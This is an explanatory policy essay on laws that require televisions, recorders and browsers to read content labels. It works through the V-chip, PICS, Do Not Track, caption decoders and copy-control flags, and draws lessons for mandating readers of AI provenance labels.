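# Requiring browsers and devices to read content labels: the V-chip, P3P, Do Not Track and AI provenance

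## What it means to require a device to read a label

A content label is machine-readable data that accompanies a file, broadcast or website and describes it, such as a television programme's age rating, an online shop's privacy practices, or a statement that an AI system generated a photograph. People do not see this data directly, so software or hardware on the user's side, called a reader, has to detect the label and then display it or act on it, for instance by blocking the programme. Laws in the European Union and California now call on AI companies to put such labels in the images, video and sound their systems produce. A label has no effect until a reader detects it, which is the argument for a reading duty, a legal requirement that makers of televisions, phones or browsers build in a working reader.

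The law required very few of the earlier schemes that people who doubt such a duty would work can cite. The clearest mandate is for the V-chip, a circuit that lets parents block television programmes by their rating. Congress required sets to include the chip but let parents decide whether to use it. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, as the Federal Register (1998) quotes it, covers every set with a screen of 13 inches or more, and the Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* dates the duty from January 1, 2000.

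P3P, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, was a voluntary standard that let websites publish their privacy policies in a form browsers could process. No US law required browsers to process them. The only legal duty fell on a small group of publishers. The E-Government Act of 2002 required federal agencies to put machine-readable policies on their sites, and P3P was the only format that qualified, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures*. With Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control, the browser instead sends the site a user's request not to be tracked or not to have their data sold. Sites were free to ignore Do Not Track, but California law requires many businesses to honour Global Privacy Control. Browser makers chose on their own to introduce warnings for sites that lack a valid HTTPS certificate, the credential behind an encrypted connection.

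That leaves the V-chip and some other hardware as actual requirements to read a label, since US law also required tuners, caption decoders and copy-control circuits in televisions and video recorders. This is much less evidence than the list of failures suggests. It also comes from appliances that change little after they leave the factory, whereas browsers change every few weeks.

### Six steps, multiplied

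A label has an effect only if six things happen in order:

1. Someone attaches a label, and a true one.
2. The label survives the journey. Converting a file or taking a screenshot of it can strip the label out.
3. A reader is present on the device.
4. The reader is active, because the maker shipped it switched on or the user found the setting.
5. The user notices what the reader displays.
6. Someone acts: a viewer stops trusting the picture, say, or decides not to share it.

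Take all the occasions on which a person meets an item that ought to carry a label. The share for which the scheme works is then

share that works = P(labelled) × P(survives | labelled) × P(reader present | survives) × P(reader active | present) × P(noticed | active) × P(acted on | noticed)

The upright bar means "given that", and each condition includes all the earlier ones, so the fourth factor is the share of active readers among devices that have a reader and have received an intact label. This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any scheme of this kind. Some invented round numbers illustrate it.

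| Step | All steps fairly good | Few people switch the reader on | The same, plus a reading duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Survives | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reader present | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Reader active | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Noticed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Acted on | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Share that works** | **53%** | **1.6%** | **3.3%** |

If a scheme has six steps and each succeeds nine times in ten, it fails in almost half of cases. If only half of all devices have a reader, and only one person in twenty with such a device switches it on, the scheme works for fewer than two items in a hundred, with the other four steps still succeeding nine times in ten. Even if every other step were perfect, the low rate of switching on would limit the share to 5%. A law that puts a reader in every device would only double the result, because it raises the share of devices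 with a reader from half to all and leaves the other steps unchanged.

If the law also required manufacturers to ship the reader switched on, the share of cases in which someone acts on a label would rise from 3.3% to 66% only if everyone behaved like the one person in twenty who now turns the setting on. The rates of 0.9 for noticing and acting were measured on those people, and there is no reason to expect the same of everybody else. If the other nineteen notice the label three times in ten, and act on three in ten of those, the share would be about 10%, which is still a large gain. Success rates measured on volunteers are a poor guide to what a mandate would do, because the mandate brings in people who are less likely to notice the label or act on it.

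When the device itself acts on a label, as the V-chip does when it blocks a programme, the last two steps happen in advance. The parent decides once, when setting the rule, and doesn't need to notice anything afterwards, so most of the risk on the user's side is that the parent never turns the V-chip on. If a browser only displays an AI label, the user has to notice it and decide what to make of it every time.

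### PICS and the missing labels

On the web, the idea dates to 1995, when several governments proposed restricting what people could put online. The US proposal became the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which made it a felony to send "indecent" material to minors over the internet or post it where they could see it. The Supreme Court struck it down a year later. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's standards body, responded to the proposals with the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS). According to Cranor's *The Role of Privacy Advocates and Data Protection Authorities in the Design* (2002), its backers launched it mainly as an alternative to such legislation. P3P later grew out of the same work.

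PICS separated the label from the decision about what to do with it. In *PICS*, Resnick and Miller (1996) compared the standard to a rule that sets where a label goes on a package and in what font, but not what it says. Their sample label gives a web page scores of 3 for language, 2 for sex and 0 for violence. Software on the family computer would compare those scores with limits set by a parent, then block the page or show it. The software could find the label in the page's own code, receive it from the site's server along with the page, or fetch it from a separate "label bureau". Such a bureau let outsiders label a site without its cooperation; Resnick and Miller's example is the Simon Wiesenthal Center labelling neo-Nazi pages.

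A PICS label could optionally include a cryptographic hash of the document, a short fingerprint that reveals whether anyone has altered the document since it was labeled, and a digital signature that proves who issued the label. Hashes and signatures are also the core of C2PA, today's main open standard for recording where a media file came from.

*PICS, Censorship, & Intellectual Freedom FAQ* (Resnick, 1999) gave an early outline of the steps above, dividing the work into six jobs that different parties could do: choosing the vocabulary, assigning labels, distributing them, writing the filter, setting its criteria, and installing and running it. A government could try to take over any of the six. One option Resnick listed was to require all browsers or operating systems to include filtering software while letting users set the rules, which would apply the V-chip law's approach to the web.

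Getting browsers to read labels proved easier than getting websites to supply them. Microsoft and Netscape, whose browsers dominated the market, both announced PICS-compatible products in early 1996, but few websites were labelled. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Web content labelling* describes a conscientious webmaster at the British provider Demon Internet puzzling over how to score a Guy Fawkes page that mentioned interrogation methods of 1605. It reports that only a minority of webmasters added even a generic label to a corporate site. Berkun's *Should websites get movie style age ratings?*, which gives Microsoft's side, says that the company had nothing it could market to parents and that nobody had a plan for rating so many sites. The W3C's *PICS Superseded by POWDER* (2009) advised against any further development of PICS software.

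Few pages carried labels, so the first factor in the formula was close to zero. Resnick had anticipated this problem. According to the FAQ, labelling works only if a high share of the relevant material is labelled, whether the filter blocks pages labelled as bad or blocks everything except pages labelled as good. With so few labels, a parent could choose only between a filter that blocked almost nothing and one that blocked almost the whole web.

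Phil Archer worked from 2000 to 2008 for the Internet Content Rating Association, which inherited the main PICS vocabulary. In *Why simple content labelling is guaranteed to fail*, Archer writes that a child-protection scheme that relies solely on labels from willing publishers, and on filters that read nothing else, will fail again just as completely. In a message to a W3C mailing list, Archer (2011) added that the filters people actually used worked well without labels. But the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Using Internet Standards to Keep Kids Away from Adult Content Online* describes a narrower kind of self-labelling that does seem to work. Most adult sites willingly mark themselves as adults-only, because the mark is easy to add and they want to avoid the legal trouble that comes with child visitors, and parents can set most children's devices to block sites that carry it. PICS,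 by contrast, needed the owner of every page, even one about gardening, to fill in a form for no benefit.

In *Experiences from the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA)*, Archer sets three conditions for a useful label: labelling takes little effort, labelled sites offer users a better experience, and people can trust the labels. AI labels should at least do better on effort, since a company that runs an image generator can have its software label every output automatically, but the other two conditions are harder to meet.

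### Lessig and Resnick's proposal

If publishers will not label voluntarily, a law can make them. The best-known proposal of this kind is by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and Paul Resnick, who co-wrote the PICS paper. *Zoning Speech on the Internet* (Lessig and Resnick 1999) deals with material that US law allows adults to see but lets states keep from children. The site's operator knows what the material is and the visitor knows their own age, but neither knows both. The paper argues that one side therefore has to inform the other, so either the site tags its speech or the visitor carries a tag.

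The drafted statute has the visitor carry the tag, although people often remember the proposal as a browser that reads labels. A browser in "kids mode" signals to every site that its user is a minor, and the site must then withhold material harmful to minors and not collect data that identifies the child. The proposal discusses the reverse design only afterwards, in which the site tags its pages and the browser does the blocking. Both designs would block exactly the same items, but with the signal every site learns which visitors are children, while with labels every visitor can see which pages are unsuitable for children.

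That leak of information later mattered to Lessig. In *Constitutional Law and the Law of Cyberspace*, Lessig (2002) pointed out that a browser that asks for child-safe pages also reveals to anyone looking for children that its user is probably a child, and that a hidden tag on the page avoids this. Lessig (2006) worked out the tag in detail in *code v2*. A site puts the code <H2M>, for "harmful to minors", around the passages in question, and a browser in kids mode leaves out whatever is between the marks. Other visitors notice no change.

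None of these versions requires browsers to read the labels. The law binds only the sites, and Lessig expected that once sites had to tag, browser makers would have a reason to build the filter and parents would have a reason to choose a browser that had it. That expectation is reasonable for children, because parents want the blocking to happen, and Lessig and Resnick call regulation that protects children a special case for that reason. It is much less reasonable for a label that tells adults where a picture came from. If few people would switch browsers for that information, the market will not produce browsers that read the label, and the argument for a mandate has to start from that problem.

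Lessig and Linda Hodge also disagreed about whether the filter should be on by default. Lessig wanted parents to switch it on themselves and said that those who did not know how ought to learn. At the workshop where he presented the idea, Hodge replied that most parents were not using the filters they already had and suggested shipping this one switched on.

Lessig and Resnick's analysis of incentives has held up better than their statute. If a device blocks everything without a label, publishers have a reason to label, and some have a reason to lie. If it lets unlabelled material through, a publisher who labels can only lose audience, so the law has to threaten a penalty to get publishers to label. AI provenance has both problems. Someone using an AI-made picture to deceive people will leave off or strip out any mark that identifies it as AI-made, because the mark would give the deception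 away. A credential certifying that a picture is a camera photograph makes people trust the picture, so forgers will want to counterfeit the credential.

### What preference signals can teach

Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control are preference signals, in the same family as the kids-mode signal. The browser sends the user's preference, and the site is supposed to comply. Lessig and Resnick credit Lorrie Cranor, one of P3P's designers, with first suggesting the symmetry between tagging speech and tagging people. The symmetry is real but limited, because a signal has fewer steps than a label. The browser has to send it, and the site has to recognise and obey it. The browser creates the signal afresh with each request, so it doesn't pass through editing programs and social networks that could remove it. Nobody has to check that it is genuine as they would a claim about a photograph, and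 the user doesn't have to notice anything.

The failure of Do Not Track is therefore good evidence of what happens when acting on a signal is left to companies that lose money by honoring it and break no law by ignoring it. Requiring browsers to read labels would not have helped, because browsers were already doing their part by sending the signal. The failure is also relevant to defaults, since a signal that the browser sends automatically can be interpreted differently from one that the user has chosen. It is not evidence about whether labels survive, whether they are true or whether viewers pay attention to them.

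Global Privacy Control is more instructive than Do Not Track because it sends much the same signal and adds a legal duty to obey it. Comparing the two can show how much that duty affects whether companies obey the signal. The result applies to content labels only where a company has to act on them, for example a social network that must display a label or a browser that must block a file, because a law cannot order viewers to disbelieve a picture.

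## Reading duties that law imposed on hardware: tuners, caption decoders and copy-control flags

US lawmakers and regulators have tried several times since 1962 to require televisions and recorders to read particular signals. The results depended mostly on factors outside the device, such as whether anyone sent the signals and whether owners wanted their devices to read them.

### UHF tuners

The earliest case concerns a broadcast signal rather than a label, but it shows a deadlock that can also arise between labels and the browsers or devices that read them. American television stations in the 1950s broadcast on two bands, very high frequency (VHF, channels 2 to 13) and ultra-high frequency (UHF, channel 14 and up), but most sets could tune only VHF. The economist Douglas Webbink describes the result in *The Impact of UHF Promotion*. Few viewers would pay extra for a UHF set while there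 was so little to watch on it, and few companies would open a UHF station while so few homes could receive it. The number of commercial UHF stations fell from 121 in 1954 to 75 in 1960.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, had been testing another remedy, which was to make certain cities all-UHF so that people there had to buy new sets. Station owners and viewers in those cities protested, and so did their representatives in Congress. A tuner mandate spread the cost over everyone who later bought a television. The US Congress, in *Public Law 87-529* (1962), known as the All-Channel Receiver Act, let the FCC require sets "capable of adequately receiving" every television channel and banned interstate shipment of sets that broke the FCC's rules. The FCC applied the requirement to sets shipped after April 30, 1964. Webbink's figures cover the years around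 that date:

| Year | Homes with a UHF set | Commercial UHF stations | Commercial VHF stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 7.3% | 91 | 466 |
| 1964 | 9.6% | 88 | 476 |
| 1965 | 15.8% | 88 | 481 |
| 1966 | 27.6% | 99 | 486 |
| 1967 | 42.1% | 118 | 492 |
| 1969 | 54.9% | 168 | 506 |

The mandate put UHF tuners into homes, but only as fast as people replaced their televisions. Five years after it began, just over half of homes could receive UHF, counting any home with at least one new set, even if its other sets were old.

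The law's effect on the number of UHF stations is less certain. The number did not grow until a fair share of homes could watch them, then almost doubled in four years, which fits the theory behind the law. But Webbink points out that VHF channels were running out at the same time. By January 1970 stations occupied 508 of the 551 commercial VHF channels in the FCC's plan, so a company that wanted to open a station often could do so only on UHF.

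UHF stations did not become much more profitable either. The share that made money fell from 57.3% in 1962 to 44.9% in 1968, partly because new stations usually lose money at first. Webbink thought direct subsidies would probably have helped UHF stations far more, at a lower cost to society.

### Tuners that barely worked

A set with a UHF tuner could still show a poor picture. Before the Act passed, FCC chairman Newton Minow warned the Senate that some manufacturers might fit "a mere token UHF receiver component" to undercut their competitors. In response, the Senate added the word "adequately" to the bill.

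According to Judge Tamm's 1980 opinion in *Electronic Industries Association Consumer Electronics Group v. Federal Communications Commission*, the FCC capped the noise that a UHF tuner could add to the picture, which viewers see as snow, at 18 decibels. UHF tuners typically added 14 to 18 decibels and VHF tuners 6 to 8. The FCC estimated that cutting the noise by 6 decibels would improve the average viewer's picture by one grade, for instance from "marginal" to "passable". A station would have to quadruple its power to get the same improvement. The FCC did not require click-stop UHF tuning until 1970, or a UHF antenna on every set that came with a VHF one until 1976.

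In 1978 the FCC ordered manufacturers to reduce tuner noise to 14 decibels and later to 12. They sued over the 12-decibel limit and won in 1980. Judge Tamm held that Congress had authorised the FCC to demand only adequate reception, which could not mean a standard beyond existing technology. Quello (1982) wrote in *Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello* that manufacturers had since shown 12 decibels to be well within the state of the art. Judge Wald's dissent in the 1980 case quotes a Senate committee's finding in 1978, 16 years after Congress passed the Act, that its intent "has not been realized".

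If the law only requires devices to include a reader, manufacturers therefore have a reason to fit the cheapest one that qualifies. The regulator needs to set a performance standard from the start and have the power to tighten it. The browser equivalent of a token tuner might be a label display that users can reach only by going through three menus.

### Digital tuners and reluctant buyers

The FCC used the same Act again when television went digital. In 1997 it expected viewer demand to bring digital tuners into homes without a rule. By 2002 it had abandoned that expectation and ordered manufacturers to build the tuners in (FCC, 2002). The requirement started in July 2004 with half of the largest sets and was to cover all sets of 13 inches and over by July 2007, along with video recorders and DVD players that receive broadcasts.

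The manufacturers' trade association challenged the order, arguing that digital tuners were already on sale. Judge Roberts (2003), in *Consumer Electronics Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, agreed that they were. Shops offered 17 models of set-top tuner and 23 televisions with built-in tuners, and digital broadcasts reached more than 86% of the nation. But Americans bought only about 200,000 digital tuners in 2001, enough for 0.2% of the country's 105 million television households. The lack of attractive digital programmes kept the public reluctant to buy tuners, and broadcasters saw little reason to make such programmes for so small an audience.

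Lessig had counted on the market to supply browsers that filter tagged pages. Digital television signals and the products to receive them both existed, but very few people bought the products. Parents may well care more about filtering than viewers cared about a sharper picture. But the tuner figures are a reason not to rely on the market for label-reading tools that people care about less.

The association also objected that about 85% of households had cable or satellite television and would be paying for a tuner they did not need. Estimates given to the FCC put the initial extra cost per set at $169 to $250, but the FCC expected it to fall to between $50 and $75 by 2007. Roberts replied that the 1962 Act lets the FCC "impose costs on consumers for features they do not want", and that people could avoid the cost by buying a monitor with no tuner. The cost objection is weaker for software,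 which costs money to write and maintain but almost nothing to copy onto another device.

### Caption decoders

Closed captions are much closer to a content label. They are text data that travels with a programme and stays invisible until a decoder displays it. Viewers who wanted them used to connect a separate decoder to the television, which cost them $180 to $200 according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

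From July 1, 1993, the *Television Decoder Circuitry Act of 1990* required a built-in caption decoder in every television with a screen of 13 inches or more that was made in the United States or imported for use there. The decoder had to receive and display captions sent on line 21 of the television signal, in the gap between one picture and the next, so a viewer only had to press a button to see them.

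The Act did not require programmes to carry captions. Some already did. *Closed Captioning*, a timeline from Gallaudet University, dates the start of line 21 captions on CBS to 1984. Congress expected more programmes to follow, because decoders in ordinary sets would enlarge the audience for captions and so give broadcasters an incentive to provide them. It had reasoned the same way in 1962. In 1996 Congress stopped relying on the incentive alone. The Telecommunications Act, which also introduced the V-chip, required the FCC to set a schedule for captioning programmes.

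This sequence made the second duty easier to justify. If Congress had required captions in the 1980s, broadcasters would have had to pay for text that only the owners of a $200 box could see. By 1996, manufacturers had been putting decoders in every new set of ordinary size for more than two years, so compulsory captions had a growing audience from the start.

It also makes the decoder duty hard to evaluate by itself. The incentive had less than three years to work before Congress added the duty on programmes, so nobody can credit the decoders alone with the captioning that came later. Congress's quick action suggests that the incentive was not producing captions fast enough. The 1990 Act did clearly spare anyone who wanted captions a $180 purchase and a wiring job.

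Under a smaller rule, a 1990 provision of the U.S. Code on public service announcements, a station can be liable if it intentionally leaves out captions that came with an announcement. It doesn't have to add captions to an announcement that arrives without them. The rule requires an intermediary to pass a label along, which corresponds to the second of the six steps.

### Copy codes and the computer

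Copy-control codes are labels too, but many people who own a recorder would rather it ignored them. In the 1980s, the record industry worried about digital tape because digital copies stay nearly perfect through repeated copying, whereas analogue cassettes lose sound quality with each generation.

The Audio Home Recording Act took effect on October 28, 1992, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Section 1002, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media*, bans the import, manufacture or distribution of any digital audio recorder that lacks the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. Without any setup by the owner, a recorder with this system reads information sent with the music that shows whether it is under copyright and whether the source is an original or a copy. The recorder can copy an original any number of times but can't copy a copy.

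Congress required devices to read copyright-status labels but made the labels optional. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 17, §1002*, record companies do not have to encode copyright status and broadcasters do not have to transmit it, but those that do must do it accurately.

Six years later a company called Diamond brought out the Rio, a portable player about the size of an audio cassette that held roughly an hour of music in the compressed MP3 format. The record companies sued because it had no copy management system. Judge O'Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, held that it did not need one, and the reasoning turned on the Act's definitions:

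- The Act covers a machine only if the main purpose of its recording function is to make digital audio copies. A computer's main purpose is to run programs and store their data, so computers are exempt.
- The copy has to come from a "digital musical recording", meaning an object such as a compact disc that holds only sounds and material incidental to them. A hard drive also holds programs, so it does not count.
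- The Rio copied its music from a computer's hard drive. It was therefore not making the kind of copy that the Act regulates.

The court also rejected the argument that the Rio recorded from a "transmission", the other route into the Act.

The lower court had warned that this reading would make the law ineffective, because anyone could avoid it by passing music through a computer. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true but said Congress seemed to have created the loophole on purpose.

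Extending the Act to the Rio would have achieved very little. MP3 files generally carried no copy codes, so a compliant player would have had no copying limits to apply. Under the system's technical rules, a recorder that receives music without codes treats it as an original, copies it and marks the copy as an original too. Someone could therefore remove a recording's protection by converting it to MP3, which dropped the codes, a practice the opinion calls laundering.

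### Videotape: a duty on the reader and a limit on the label

Congress had meanwhile imposed a copy-control duty for videotape in section 1201(k) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of October 1998. It is a rare law that regulates both the use of a label and the devices that must respond to it. Some commercial tapes and broadcasts carried a copy-protection signal that disrupted a recorder's automatic gain control, the circuit that adjusts the strength of the incoming picture. A manufacturer could defeat the protection by designing a recorder with a circuit that the signal didn't affect.

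The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* describes a rule that required new VHS recorders and most other new analogue video recorders to respond to the copy-control signal from April 2000, 18 months after enactment. A recorder could either detect the signal and refuse to record, or make a recording that played back visibly distorted. From the day of enactment, manufacturers also could not redesign a complying model so that it no longer complied.

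In return, Congress restricted when copyright owners could use the signal. They may put it on pre-recorded tapes and pay-per-view programmes. On subscription channels, they may use it to stop viewers from copying a recording, but not from making the first one. They may not use it on ordinary free broadcasts, so viewers can still record those. A company that breaks either the device requirement or these limits risks statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per violation.

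The scheme is the simplest of these duties as written, because it needed no action from the viewer and dealt with one known signal. It applies only to machines that make analogue recordings on magnetic tape, and it exempts professional equipment and second-hand recorders. We cannot tell from the text of the law how much copying it prevented.

The same chapter has a broader rule that forbids removing or altering information such as a work's title or its author's name without permission, if the person knows or has reason to know that this will help or hide copyright infringement. The rule would not apply to someone who strips the label from a picture to mislead people about its origin without infringing anyone's copyright. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

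### The broadcast flag

In November 2003 the FCC tried to impose its own copy-control duty. It ordered that televisions, computers and other devices able to receive digital broadcasts must recognise the "broadcast flag", a code inside the broadcast, if they were made on or after July 1, 2005. A device that detected the flag would have had to stop its owner from redistributing the programme, for instance over the internet.

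Studios and broadcasters wanted the rule because they feared that unrestricted copying would drive the most valuable programmes to pay television. Thousands of people wrote to the FCC to oppose it. Converge Digest reported that broadcasters could choose whether to send the flag.

The duty to obey the broadcast flag never took effect. On May 6, 2005, eight weeks before the deadline, Judge Edwards (2005) held in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* that the FCC had no authority to impose it. The FCC had no specific statute to cite and relied on its general powers over communication by wire and radio. Edwards held that those powers cover a television only while it is receiving a broadcast, and the flag did nothing until the transmission was over. The All-Channel Receiver Act also counted against the FCC, because Congress would hardly have needed to grant it a limited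 power over tuners in 1962 if it already had a general power over receivers.

The court did not decide whether the flag would have reduced copying, so the flag's defeat is not evidence of whether such a reader works. The ruling does affect whether a US agency could require AI label readers without new legislation. An FCC order that browsers display the label would face the same objection, because a browser acts on a picture after the file has arrived.

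The case also shows how an automatic reader can block a lawful use. Librarians at North Carolina State University were helping a professor put short clips of a Univision show online, behind a password, for a distance-learning course in Spanish. The FCC did not dispute that this was lawful. The court found a substantial probability that the flag rule would have prevented it, since a device that obeys the flag applies the same limits to teaching as to piracy.

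### Whose interest the reader serves

| Duty | Did law also require labels? | Works without user set-up? | Who wanted it | What fell outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UHF tuners (1962) | No | No, the viewer tunes in | UHF stations and the FCC | Sets already in homes |
| Caption decoders (1990) | Not until the 1996 Act | No, the viewer presses a button | Deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers | Small screens, some computers |
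| Serial Copy Management System (1992) | No, but any code had to be true | Yes | Record companies | Computers, the Rio |
| Section 1201(k) (1998) | No, and law limited their use | Yes | Owners of film and television copyrights | Digital and professional recorders |
| Broadcast flag (2003, never in force) | No | Yes | Studios and broadcasters | Devices without a digital tuner |

The tuner and the caption decoder had the best results, even though both required the viewer to act. Automatic operation would have spared viewers the last steps in the formula, but they made the effort because they wanted the channel or the captions. A copy-control circuit has to work automatically because hardly anyone would switch on a feature that stops them from copying, and the same people have a reason to look for a machine without it. By 1999 such machines were easy to find, because every home computer was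 exempt. This difference in motive is a plausible explanation for the results, but five cases, one of which never came into force, are too few to prove a rule.

An AI label reader would fall between the two groups. The owner of a browser has no reason to defeat it, whereas the owner of a recorder might have reason to defeat a copy-control flag. But few people are likely to want to know a picture's origin as much as deaf viewers want captions, which let them follow programmes they otherwise could not. Use of a label reader that owners merely tolerate will depend much more on its default setting than use of the caption button did.

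None of the five duties came with a requirement to label. Congress later added one for captions but never did for music, and the devices ended up with no labels to read on the format that people actually used. By contrast, some laws already require AI companies to attach labels. A duty to read them would therefore do less to increase labeling than the tuner and caption laws were meant to do. It could still encourage those who label by choice, such as a newspaper that signs its photographs.

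The exemptions also depended on how Congress defined the devices. In the 1990 Act, Congress told the FCC to keep captions available as video technology changed. The FCC (1995) therefore applied the duty to computers that could receive television and came with a monitor of 13 inches or more, but it exempted plug-in television cards and computers sold without a monitor. It later added digital televisions, and the National Association of the Deaf's *Television Decoder Circuitry Act* also lists stand-alone digital tuners and set-top boxes. The audio law instead defined a recorder by its primary purpose, which exempted computers. Phones and browsers have no single purpose either, so the same wording in a law on AI labels would exempt nearly every device people use to look at pictures.

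## The V-chip: a reader in most televisions that few parents switched on

The V-chip reads programme ratings from the same hidden line of the television signal that carried closed captions. Unlike the copy-control circuits, it usually had labels to read, because the networks were already rating most of their programmes before V-chip sets went on sale. It is therefore the best test of what happens when labels and readers are both in place but the user has to switch the reader on.

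### How a television blocks a programme

A network or station encodes a rating in the programme's signal. The rating starts with an age category: TV-Y (all children), TV-Y7 (age 7 and up), TV-G (general audience), TV-PG (parental guidance suggested), TV-14 (possibly unsuitable for children under 14) or TV-MA (adults). It may also include letters for violence (V), sexual situations (S), coarse language (L), suggestive dialogue (D) and, in children's programmes, fantasy violence (FV). A drama rated TV-14-V, for example, contains violence that the industry considers intense.

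To use the chip, a parent opens a menu with the remote control, enters a password and chooses which ratings to block. The FCC's *Technical Requirements to Enable Blocking of Video Programming based on Program Ratings* (1998) requires the television to mute the sound, black out or scramble the picture, and remove the captions when it receives a blocked rating. If a parent blocks TV-PG, the set must also be able to block TV-14 and TV-MA automatically. The FCC preferred blocking by rating to an older feature that blocked programmes by date, time and channel, because parents had to study the listings in advance and the block failed whenever a channel moved the programme.

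The FCC left most of the remaining design, including the security features, to manufacturers. It reasoned that manufacturers had "every incentive" to suit their customers, who could try a set in the shop before buying it.

### Compulsory chips, semi-voluntary ratings

Section 551 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, reproduced in the FCC's *Excerpts from V-Chip Legislation*, made the chip compulsory but gave the television industry a year to write a rating system acceptable to the FCC and agree to transmit the ratings. If the industry failed, the FCC would appoint an advisory committee and draw up guidelines itself. Congress specified that this power did not authorise ratings based on political or religious content.

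Many in the industry opposed the V-chip because they feared losing viewers and advertising revenue. According to the Congressional Research Service, executives met President Clinton on February 29, 1996 and agreed, because of political pressure, to develop ratings. The first ratings appeared on screen in January 1997 and gave only ages. Critics complained that they did not tell parents why a programme had its rating, and the industry added the content letters that October.

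In March 1998, the FCC accepted the ratings and issued its technical order. Manufacturers had to put the chip in half of the affected models by July 1, 1999, and in all of them six months later. The requirement covered computers sold with a television tuner and a large enough screen, but not video delivered over the internet.

New sets blocked nothing until someone programmed them. The law required only a feature that let viewers block programmes. The FCC said sets must show unrated programmes unless the user chose otherwise, so that the chip would not disrupt normal viewing.

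The FCC had also proposed forbidding broadcasters and cable systems from deleting ratings, but dropped the idea because the industry had promised to pass them on. The industry seems to have kept that promise reasonably well. According to the Congressional Research Service, a February 2000 survey by an FCC task force found that most networks were transmitting ratings, and that the others planned to start soon or were exempt news and sports channels.

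Two major networks, NBC and Black Entertainment Television, still used only the age categories, so a parent who blocked only the letter V would not have blocked violent programmes on NBC. The FCC had foreseen this gap and urged manufacturers to display a warning about it, but did not require one.

### From owning a V-chip to using it

In May and June 2001 the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health-research charity, had interviewers telephone a national random sample of 800 parents with children aged 2 to 17. It counted parents as V-chip owners if they had bought a television since January 2000. The results, published in the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Few Parents Use V-Chip to Block TV Sex and Violence*, show where the V-chip lost its potential users:

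| Stage | Share of the previous group | Share of all parents |
|---|---|---|
| Owned a V-chip television | 40% | 40% |
| Knew that they owned one | 47% | 19% |
| Had programmed it to block programmes | 36% | 7% |

The last figure is the product of the three rates, 0.40 × 0.47 × 0.36 = 0.068. In terms of the six steps, 40% of parents had a reader and 17% of those readers were active. The mandate could raise only the share of parents who had a reader. If every parent had owned a V-chip set and nothing else had changed, 17% would have used it.

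Use had roughly doubled by Kaiser's 2004 survey, to 15% of all parents, or 42% of those who knew they had a V-chip. These figures imply that about 36% of parents knew they had one, up from 19% in 2001. Most of the growth therefore came from more parents having a V-chip and knowing about it, as families replaced their televisions. The rate of use among those parents rose only from 36% to 42%.

The newest figures come from the industry and do not separate the V-chip from other parental controls. *Joint Comments* (2026), filed with the FCC by the film, broadcasting and cable trade associations (the Motion Picture Association, National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA), cites an online survey of 1,062 parents in September 2024. The survey, which Hart Research conducted for the board that oversees the ratings, found that 40% of parents used either a V-chip or the parental controls on their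 cable or satellite system, up from 26% in 2020.

The same survey shows how far viewing has moved away from the signals the chip reads. In it, 87% of parents said their children had watched programmes on streaming services in the previous two weeks, and 51% said the same of live broadcast, cable or satellite television. More parents (59%) used the controls on phones, apps and streaming services than used the V-chip and cable controls combined. Streaming services have built controls that use the television ratings, although the 1998 order did not cover internet video. As Lessig expected, companies will supply this kind of reader without a mandate when enough parents want it.

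### The Philadelphia experiment

Jordan and Woodard's *Parents’ Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children’s Television Use* describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center gave away televisions and observed how parents used the V-chip. It ran in the Philadelphia area from November 1999 to November 2000. A survey could only have compared parents who happened to buy a new television with those who did not.

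The researchers recruited 167 families with a child aged 7 to 10, of whom 17 dropped out or moved away. They assigned the remaining 150 at random to three groups:

- Fifty-eight families received a 27-inch RCA television with a V-chip. The researchers showed the mothers how to program the chip and explained the ratings in detail.
- Fifty-two families received the same television and a tour of its features, which included the parental-controls menu along with the colour settings and the sleep timer.
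- Forty families received money and no television.

Researchers interviewed each family twice by phone and twice at home, and mothers kept logs of what they and their children watched. The researchers hid the purpose of the study, and only 11% of parents guessed it. In the group without a free set, five families acquired a V-chip television during the year. Two of them realised the set had a V-chip, and none used it.

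The other 110 families did only a little better:

| After one year | Detailed instruction (58) | Brief tour (52) | All (110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-chip switched on | 6 (10%) | 3 (6%) | 9 (8%) |
| Had tried it, but it was off | 15 (26%) | 9 (17%) | 24 (22%) |
| Had never tried it | 37 (64%) | 40 (77%) | 77 (70%) |

Of the 24 families that tried the chip but did not have it on at the end, 14 got it working and then turned it off, and the other ten could not get it to work. In all, 23 families blocked something at some point, but fewer than half were still doing so at the final visit. Surveys that ask parents whether they have ever programmed the chip may therefore overstate how many have it on.

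Of the families given detailed instruction, 36% tried the chip, against 23% of the others. Jordan and Woodard report this difference as significant, but with groups this small, a standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.13, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. Even if instruction did help, nine in ten families who had a personal lesson at home had the chip off a year later, so a public information campaign is unlikely to do better.

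The Philadelphia researchers told every family with a free set that it could block programmes, but only 8% had the V-chip on at the end of the experiment. In the Kaiser survey, 36% of parents who knew about their V-chip had programmed it. The two figures measure slightly different things, but parents who already knew about their chip had probably taken more interest in it from the start, so the survey doesn't show that other parents would use it as often once they learned about it.

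### Five menus and a forgotten password

The FCC had trusted competition to produce a chip that parents could use easily. On the RCA set, a parent had to get through at least five menus, which disappeared if the parent was too slow. Several families missed the last step, locking the settings with a password, and did not know that their choices had no effect. When the researchers asked mothers to block violent TV-MA programmes, only 27% felt able to do it.

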